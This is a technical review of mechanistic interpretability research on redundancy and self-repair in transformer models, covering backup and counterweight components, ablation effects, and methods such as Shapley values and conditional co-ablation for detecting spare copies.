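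Superposition can produce a null result without redundancy. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, zeroing one coordinate of an activation along that direction lowers the concept's strength by 1/768, or 0.13%. Each of the other 767 coordinates holds its own small part of the concept, not a spare copy. D'Souza's first experiment included removals of this kind.

A network can encode a concept redundantly even when it relies on superposition to cope with limited space. Several components can write along the same direction, which uses extra weights, heads or neurons but no further dimensions of the residual stream.

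### Why training leaves spare copies

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how such copies form in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two images with random labels, followed by another image from one of the two classes, and the model had to give the matching label. After training, it was right 99.99% of the time. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head in that layer had almost no effect. With only the strongest head left in that layer, accuracy was still 98%.

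Singh and colleagues then trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight. Every version learned the task nearly perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. The additional heads were therefore unnecessary for the final solution, although they seem to have sped up learning. The full model was overparameterised, meaning it had more capacity than its task required. The experiment shows how copies can arise, but not how common they are in large models, because the task is far simpler than language.

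Ordinary training plausibly explains the surplus. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so if several heads can reduce the error, it tends to develop several. Once the error is close to zero, there is little pressure to remove any, because the training objective depends on the model's output and not on how many components produced it. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, does not discourage duplicates either. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights of 0.5 add only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

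Dropout may add to this tendency. It sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so a model that relies on a single copy makes errors whenever that copy drops out. But Singh and colleagues found redundancy without using dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) took a trained English-to-Russian translation model, gave each encoder head a gate that could close, and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The encoder could lose 38 of its 48 heads with a drop of only 0.15 BLEU. The 38 heads were not necessarily copies of the others, because some functions moved to the remaining heads as the model retrained, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations.

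Voita and colleagues also compared pruned models with models of the same reduced size trained from scratch. In one comparison, the pruned model scored 29.36 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.95. The gap is small, but it fits the finding that extra heads help during training even if the final model doesn't need them.

The surplus seems to develop over time. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning test throughout the training of a smaller German-to-English model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From epoch 10, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original score. The test does not show whether the dispensable heads were copies of others or were no longer used.

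### Six neurons and all their subsets

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every combination of removals. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated which MLP neurons mattered most for the next token on each of ten million prompts, then grouped neurons that often mattered together. The six neurons in one group, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an".

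The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after an ablation measures the damage, and is 0 if the predictions are identical. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect in most cases.

For the full test, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community was found to be necessary and sufficient. They removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers, except four that matter for many kinds of text, and tried all 64 subsets of the community. The table gives some of the results.

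| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

This meets the definition of redundancy because removing the whole group does harm, even though removing any one neuron does not. It also shows why ranking neurons by ablating them one at a time can fail. The neuron in layer 14 does more on its own than any other, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing.

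Shilov and colleagues call the pattern redundant voting, with neurons making unequal and partly interchangeable contributions. It can arise even when the neurons don't duplicate each other's computation. Suppose a model chooses between two words, the correct one leads by 5 logits, and each of six neurons contributes 1.67 to that lead. The contributions simply add, but removing one neuron gives a KL divergence of only 0.02, because the correct word still has a probability of 96.6%. Removing two gives 0.14, three 0.65, and all six 4.9. The softmax at the end of the model is saturated, much like the attention head in the four-dimensional example. Measuring the change in logits after removing each subset of neurons would show how much of the redundancy comes from the neurons and how much from the softmax.

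Other communities are more fragile. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, helps the model copy a name or term from earlier in the text, such as a filename. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy therefore varies between behaviours within the same model, so a result for grammar or copying may not hold for stereotypes. The discovered communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and most of these communities dealt with set phrases or the frequency of particular words.

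### Names and descriptions in Laya

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a description, such as a company department and the requests it handles. A marker token precedes each option in the input, and the model computes the option's score at that marker. Khan and colleagues could delete the descriptions from the input, block attention from each marker to its option's name, or do both. The table gives the accuracy of their fine-tuned version on 951 questions, with attention to names blocked in all 28 layers.

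| | Names accessible | Names blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions present | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Descriptions deleted | 83.8% | 12.7% |

Performance falls only a little when the model loses either source but collapses when it loses both, as with an OR gate. Some of the redundancy is in the input, because a name and its description usually point to the same answer. The last figure may also overstate the effect, since random guessing would give about 25%. Intervening on both sources seems to push the model toward wrong answers as well as deprive it of information.

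To find where the model uses the names, Khan and colleagues moved each name to another option's description. On a sample of 320 such questions, the fine-tuned model chose the option with the correct name, and therefore the wrong description, 66.9% of the time. Blocking attention from markers to names in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2%. Blocking it in a single layer changed the rate by at most 41.2 points, in layer 16. Removing any single attention head changed it by at most 8.8 points.

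Khan and colleagues write that the model reads the name "redundantly" across several layers, meaning that each layer carries part of the signal. The layers are not redundant by the stricter definition, because removing layer 16 alone has about four fifths of the effect of removing all four. The heads come closer to a distributed encoding. Removing the 20 most influential heads reduced the rate from 75.0% to 65.0% on question types that were not used to select the heads. Removing 40 reduced it to 40.6%, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions from 90.3% to 74.7%.

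Another version of Laya was trained on examples with altered names so that it would rely on descriptions. It followed the misplaced name only 11.2% of the time, but the rate rose to 55.9% when Khan and colleagues blocked attention from markers to descriptions in layers 14 to 17. Training had strengthened the connection to the descriptions and left the competing connection to the names in place. Testing the name connection in the intact model would have shown little effect, even though that connection could still determine the answer.

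### Overlapping effects in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features from layers 0, 5 and 11, alone and in combination, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. The experiment covered eight sets of three features, most of them related to the same biological process, with 200 cells for each combination.

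Kendiukhov divided the effect of removing features together by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The ratio averaged about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Once two features were gone, removing the third added very little, with median effects between 0.006 and 0.184 standard deviations. Kendiukhov takes the falling ratio as evidence that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

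If either of two features is enough on its own, removing one has almost no effect but removing both has a large one, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is far above 1. The ratio is 1 if the features contribute independently, and below 1 if their effects overlap, for example because one feature depends on another. If three features form a chain and removing any one has the full effect, the ratio is 0.5 for pairs and 0.33 for triples. The features in this experiment came from successive layers, so partial chains are a reasonable explanation for its ratios below 1. Kendiukhov found a joint effect larger than the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases, which suggests that few of these features could substitute for one another.

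## What the rest of the model does when a component is removed

When a researcher removes a component, later components receive a different residual stream, and some of them produce different outputs as a result. If these changes partly restore the original behaviour, the effect is called self-repair. The name is a little misleading, because the model's weights stay the same.

Researchers disagree about why later components offset the loss of a removed one. Some may be backups, which contribute little until the signal they can replace is missing. Others may counteract the component during normal operation and stop when it is removed.

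### Backup and negative heads in GPT-2 Small

The first clear case came from a small grammatical task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing name is the indirect object. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object's name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the subject's name ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

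Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. The three main name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. They guessed that this reduces the loss from confident mistakes.

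They then removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. Several heads that had barely affected the output now contributed most of the difference, and Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name movers. Both negative heads became less negative, and 10.7 began to push the output towards the right name.

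The eight heads labelled "backup" are a mixed group. Only four closely resembled name movers, and the cut-off for inclusion was arbitrary. Two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the removed heads 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before the third removed head, 10.0. They cannot receive output from any of the three, so their own output cannot have changed in response to the removal.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary". Without the name movers' prediction, the head suppresses "Mary" much less.

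To measure how much this matters for self-repair, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change. Most of the rest came from heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model and responded through a different mechanism. For example, head 10.6's direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21, according to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). So both kinds of response seem to occur in the same small circuit.

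### Direct and total effects

Detecting self-repair requires distinguishing a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the component's output adds to a token's logit, with every other component held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets all later components recompute their outputs.

*The Hydra Effect* compared the direct and total effects of removing a layer from a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect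 in most layers and on most prompts.

Later layers offset the loss in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer raised the correct token's logit more than it had before the removal. They named this the Hydra effect. In the intact model, late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely token, which they called erasure. These layers lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was removed.

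A toy model in the paper shows why a single ablation cannot tell these apart. Let a component write x, which normally equals u, and let a later component add f, so the output is y = x + f. There are two ways to make y insensitive to the removal of x:

- Under erasure, f = −x. The output is 0 whether x is present or not.
- Under self-repair, f = 0 while x is intact and f = u once it is gone. The output is u in both cases.

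In both cases, setting x to zero changes f by u and leaves y the same. The difference is visible only in the intact model, where the second component either cancels the first or does nothing.

When a layer was removed, later layers compensated only in part. Their response was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was also fairly regular. For attention layer 23, a linear fit on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs erasing less.

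Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 can compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training itself occasionally breaks components, which favors robustness. They did not test this conjecture.

### Repair after the loss of a single head

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and the IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and used general pretraining text. They measured

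self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family they tested, but the amount varied greatly. The rest of the model could compensate almost fully for removing a head on one token and not at all on the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of the self-repair.

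Part of the effect came from the final LayerNorm, which has no special knowledge of the missing head. It divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

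Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

How often the LayerNorm scale falls depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale fell in 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's share at roughly 30%, but they describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of self-repair, which are different quantities. They warn against treating the figure as precise.

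Part of the compensation also came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often worked by what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

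Rushing and Nanda also describe one way true backups could arise, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name, whenever the residual stream contains a signal that the job needs doing. The first head to do the job changes the signal, so later heads stay inactive. Removing the first head leaves the signal in place, and a later head does the job instead. In support, they found that the backup name movers began copying names when given the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive. However, induction heads did not seem to benefit from such repair, so the hypothesis may apply only to some jobs.

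### Treating an ablation as a dose

Removing a component gives only two measurements of a later component, one before the removal and one after. These can't show whether the later component switched on when the signal fell below some threshold or responded in proportion as the signal fell. To find out, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact, and the analysis included only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. The verdict margin is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

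In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried over half of the margin, between 52.7% and 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron has activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, then

m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Setting the neuron to any value v corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, and at λ = 0 its value is halfway between the two and no longer distinguishes true from false.

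Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which changes the activation more than swapping in its value from the false statement would. On the false statement, setting it to 0 gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal instead of removing it.

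Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose two activations are close together, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in the experiments. Resample ablation draws a new dose each time. These uneven doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on general text.

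To measure what a later unit r contributes at each dose, they used two interventions, one inside the other:

1. They set the core to dose λ and record the verdict margin.
2. With the core still at that dose, they replace r's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose, and record the margin again.

The contribution of r, E_r(λ), is the first margin minus the second. It is positive when r supports the correct verdict and negative when r opposes it. The core is at the same dose in both runs, so its direct effect cancels out.

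Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The intercept own_r is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and the slope γ_r measures how that contribution depends on the core. A relay has a positive slope, so it passes on the core's signal and its contribution falls as that signal weakens. The contribution of a counterweight rises instead, because its slope is negative.

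Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the weights alone, looking for neurons and directions in attention or MLP outputs that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "fake". Of the 81 selected units that could receive the core's signal, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may differ for units outside this selection.

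They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. R² at these held-out doses ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. Because the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, the test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. A quadratic curve predicted the held-out points with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer held.

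Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Alignment did not predict a slope's sign or exact value. It also correlated about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it is hard to say which of the two it reflects.

Rescaling by the final normalisation explained little of this response. It multiplies each contribution by a positive number, which cannot change the contribution's sign, yet many counterweights changed sign. For the strongest counterweights in three of the models, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation does not shorten the residual stream the way deletion usually does.

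The base versions of the four models responded the same way, so the coupling existed before instruction tuning. In Gemma, for example, 11 units opposed the correct verdict in both the intact base and intact instruction-tuned models, and all 11 supported it at the most extreme dose.

### A counterweight that looks like a backup

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma strongly raises the logits of words such as "wrong". The line fitted to its contribution as a function of dose has an intercept of −0.218 and a slope of −0.727, averaged over true and false statements. The table gives the contribution this line predicts at each dose.

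| Dose λ | State of the core | Predicted contribution to the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.95 |
| +½ | Signal halved | −0.58 |
| 0 | No signal | −0.22 |
| −½ | Half-strength signal for the wrong verdict | +0.15 |
| −1 | Full signal for the wrong verdict | +0.51 |

The measured averages were −1.07 in the intact model and +0.54 after a full swap, so the line is a reasonable approximation at both ends.

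The line has no threshold at which a backup switches on. A researcher who tested only these two conditions could easily conclude that the neuron had detected the damage and taken over, because it opposed the correct answer in the first and supported it in the second. But halving the core's signal already raises the neuron's contribution by 0.36, and each further step of ½ raises it by the same amount.

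The neuron's apparent change of role comes mostly from the core. In the intact model, the core pushes towards the correct verdict and the neuron pushes against the core. After the swap, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so pushing against it helps the correct one. The neuron's contribution crosses zero at λ = −0.218/0.727, or about −0.3, rather than at 0, because the neuron also pushes slightly against the correct verdict when the core carries no signal.

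Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough to respond, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, compared with −0.127 for the next steepest. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' account, in which head 10.7 suppresses whatever the name movers predict.

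The other negative name mover, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled 10.7, so the curvature seems to have come from 10.7's own response to the core. The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, are backup name movers, and neither had a slope reliably different from zero.

### Recruitment or release

Removing only the core can give exactly the same result under the backup and counterweight explanations. Suppose the core adds 2.0 to the correct answer's lead and all other components add 1.0, apart from one later component. If the later component is a backup, it adds nothing while the core is present and 1.4 once the core is removed. If it is a counterweight, it subtracts 1.4 while the core is present and nothing once the core is removed. In both cases, removing the core reduces the lead by 0.6.

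| Removed | Lead with a backup | Lead with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Core | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Later component | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In both cases, removing the core lowers the lead by 0.6. The core's direct effect is 2.0, so self-repair is 1.4. The interaction (the effect of removing both components minus the sum of the separate effects) is also the same, at −1.4. The cases differ when the researcher removes only the later component, which does nothing if it is a backup and raises the lead by 1.4 if it is a counterweight. They also differ when the researcher removes both components, which lowers the lead by 2.0 with a backup and by 0.6 with a counterweight.

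Changing the core gradually is another way to tell a dormant backup from a counterweight. A dormant backup with a threshold should stay near zero as the core's signal weakens, then rise once the threshold is crossed. A counterweight should respond even to small changes, so its response should be visible without removing anything.

The case for release is strong for some components. Head 10.7, the late MLP layers in Chinchilla and many of the neurons Rushing and Nanda studied all lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also found that many such units respond smoothly, which is hard to reconcile with a switch.

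Their broader claim, that apparent self-repair is a counterweight behaving as usual, goes further than the evidence. A negative slope does not by itself mean that a component opposes the core. One of their counterweights, a direction in the output of an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral, has an intercept of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. It supports the correct verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by about 0.39 after a full swap. That is closer to a backup whose support increases, though the increase is gradual and the component was already active in the intact model. A component with an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 would fit the law perfectly while contributing nothing in the intact model.

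The dose axis could also miss some backups. In the IOI experiment, a full swap makes the core copy the other name, while deletion stops it from copying a name at all. A head that responds only to whether earlier heads have copied a name, regardless of which one, would react to deletion but hardly to a swap. This could explain why head 10.6 had almost no slope in the dose experiment but tripled its direct contribution after the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only under ablation. In the four larger models they tested only one task, at a single answer position, and in GPT-2 they tested only ten reachable heads.

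Evidence from another model suggests that both mechanisms operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As their contribution fell, copy suppression weakened almost to zero and the response from backup heads grew.

The same paper then left the retrieval heads running but removed their direct contribution from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads raised their own direct contribution, as release predicts. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully removed. Their response to full removal must therefore depend on something besides the direct signal, such as changes in the components between the retrieval heads and the backup heads.

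Present evidence suggests that release explains much of the self-repair in late MLP neurons and copy-suppression heads, while recruitment better explains at least some backup heads. The distinction matters for redundancy because a counterweight holds no spare copy of the behaviour, so a search for one would fail. A backup can replace some of the lost information, so removing it together with the core does further damage.

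Either mechanism makes a single ablation understate how strongly a component pushes the output. If the component has a backup, the ablation measures its value given that a substitute is available. If it has a counterweight, the ablation measures its net effect after opposition, which correctly reflects how much the output depends on the component but hides how much the component writes. Rushing and Nanda point out that important components often still look important after partial self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Researchers are most likely to miss components with moderate effects, since compensation can push the measured effect below their cut-off.

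A probe for a stereotype can pick out both neurons that promote a stereotyped word and neurons that suppress it, because both respond to the concept. If researchers zero these neurons together, their effects could cancel, leaving the model's preference nearly unchanged even if each neuron had a substantial effect. Such a cancellation could have gone unnoticed when D'Souza removed 400 neurons together.

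## How to detect redundancy that single removals miss

Spare copies and irrelevant components look the same when a researcher removes them one at a time. The simplest way to tell them apart is to remove two components at once and compare the joint effect with the individual effects. The table shows four arrangements of two components, A and B. In the first three, A and B together give a stereotyped word a lead of 2 logits over its alternative. In the fourth, the lead comes from other parts of the network. Each effect is the drop in the lead after a removal, and the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the individual effects.

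| Arrangement | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 1 and 1 |
| AND: both are needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 and 1 |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Only the joint removal separates the OR arrangement from two irrelevant components.

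Spare copies and counterweights both produce a positive interaction, so a positive interaction alone doesn't establish a spare copy. Removing both components does more damage than either single removal if one is a spare copy of the other, but no more than removing the core alone if the second is a counterweight that contributes nothing once the core is gone.

A Shapley value averages a component's effect over every order of removal. For two components, with Δ as the drop in the lead,

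Shapley value of A = ½ Δ(A) + ½ [Δ(A and B) − Δ(B)].

In the OR arrangement, A's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, because A matters only if B has already been removed. In the AND arrangement, it is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, because A matters only if B is still there. Shapley values therefore distinguish spare copies from irrelevant components, but not from components whose effects add up. If ten copies were each sufficient for the lead of 2, each would get 0.2, as if it contributed a tenth of the signal. D'Souza's ranking of heads has the same limitation.

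### Interactions of every order

Testing pairs fails if there are three copies, since removing any two leaves one in place. The Möbius formula extends the definition of interaction to sets of any size. For a set T of components,

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) Δ(A),

where the sum runs over all subsets A of T, |T| is the number of components in T, and Δ of the empty set is 0. For three components this gives

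I(ABC) = Δ(ABC) − Δ(AB) − Δ(AC) − Δ(BC) + Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C).

The effect of removing any set M is then the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M. The effect of removing a single component is its first-order interaction. Dividing each I(T) equally among the members of T and adding up a component's shares gives its Shapley value.

If three copies are each sufficient and the lead is 2, removing one or two of them has no effect, so I(ABC) = 2. Three components that are all needed also give I(ABC) = 2 − 6 + 6 = 2, so the sign of a higher-order interaction is hard to interpret without the lower-order ones. Here the pairwise interactions distinguish the two cases, since they are 0 for the copies and −2 for the components that are all needed.

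The full calculation is feasible for six neurons, which have 64 subsets, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Removing more components also does not always do more harm. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives the same decomposition for activation patching and applies it to the name-mover circuit. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the original outputs of the other 118 must have been reducing the difference when only the circuit's heads were replaced.

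### Backups of a known circuit

When part of a circuit is already known, there is a cheaper test. Gong, Lu and colleagues remove the known part, which they call the primary set S, and look for components whose removal now matters more than it did before. This is the method of *Conditional Co-Ablation*. For each candidate u, they compare two changes in the vector of logits z:

δ(u) = z(intact) − z(u removed)

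δ(u | S) = z(S removed) − z(S and u removed)

They measure the size of a change v by

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average of the vᵢ weighted by those probabilities. E is therefore a variance, and it is 0 if every logit shifts by the same amount, which would leave the probabilities unchanged. The score is

comp_u(S) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)).

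Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If removing u lowers the first token's logit by 0.1 in the intact model, E is 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0016. If removing u lowers that logit by 0.5 after S is removed, E is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and the score is 0.0384. A component scores 0 if it has no effect or an equal effect in both conditions. A counterweight whose effect shrinks after the core is removed gets a negative score. Since E ignores direction, a high score means that u has a larger effect after the removal, but not necessarily a helpful one.

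Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to reveal a backup. Their example contains a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, both with an activation of 1. Let q be 1 while S is present and 0 once it is removed, and let the logits be

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) a_b] w,

where a_b is the activation of b and w is a fixed vector. Unit n does not appear in the formula. While q = 1, changing a_b does nothing, so b and n have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. No score that uses only these quantities can rank b above n. Once q = 0, removing b takes w out of the logits, while removing n still changes nothing.

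The proof covers only these three kinds of measurement. In the name-mover circuit, the known backups attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and researchers can see this without removing anything. But they have to know what a backup does before they can look for its attention pattern.

The difference between the two logit changes also has an exact form:

δ(u | S) − δ(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u}), summed over all non-empty subsets R of S.

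If we expand the joint effect of S and u into interactions and subtract the effect of S alone, every term without u cancels. This leaves δ(u), the term for u by itself, plus every interaction of any order between u and members of S. The method can therefore find a third copy that pairwise tests miss, provided the other two are in S. However, it measures only the total of these interactions, so positive and negative ones can cancel.

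Not counting the intact run, scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 Small takes 283 runs over the prompts, two for each candidate and one with only S removed. Measuring every pairwise interaction between a candidate and one of the three name movers would take 567. The calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

### Results on the name-mover circuit

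Gong and colleagues set the outputs of name movers and backups to zero, separately and together. On their prompts, the intact model scored the correct name 2.57 logits above the incorrect one.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate removals. For random sets of the same size, the joint damage was roughly equal to the sum. Within each group, the joint drop was also close to the sum, so the redundancy lies between the groups. Removing both groups caused a drop of 1.30 logits, compared with 0.28 and 0.30 for each group alone, which leaves an interaction of 0.72 logits.

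About half of the margin survives the removal of all eleven heads, so they don't fully explain it. Heads other than the eight backups also compensate for the missing name movers. The backups' combined direct contribution rose by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68, but that of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, so part of their rise is probably weaker suppression.

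Gong and colleagues tested their ranking by calculating its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would average 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal once the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
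| Sum of pairwise interactions with the name movers | 0.927 |
| Growth in the effect, comp_u(S) | 0.941 |
| Attention to the correct name in the intact model | 0.96 |

A head's effect after another component is removed is a poor measure of redundancy on its own, because it is also large for heads that already mattered before the removal. Subtracting the head's effect before the removal accounts for most of the improvement in detection. Higher-order interactions add little here, since the sum of pairwise interactions works almost as well.

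Despite an AUC of 0.941, the ranking still has errors near the top, where they matter most. Only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and six were among the top 20. Some of the unexpected heads may be unlabelled backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held instead.

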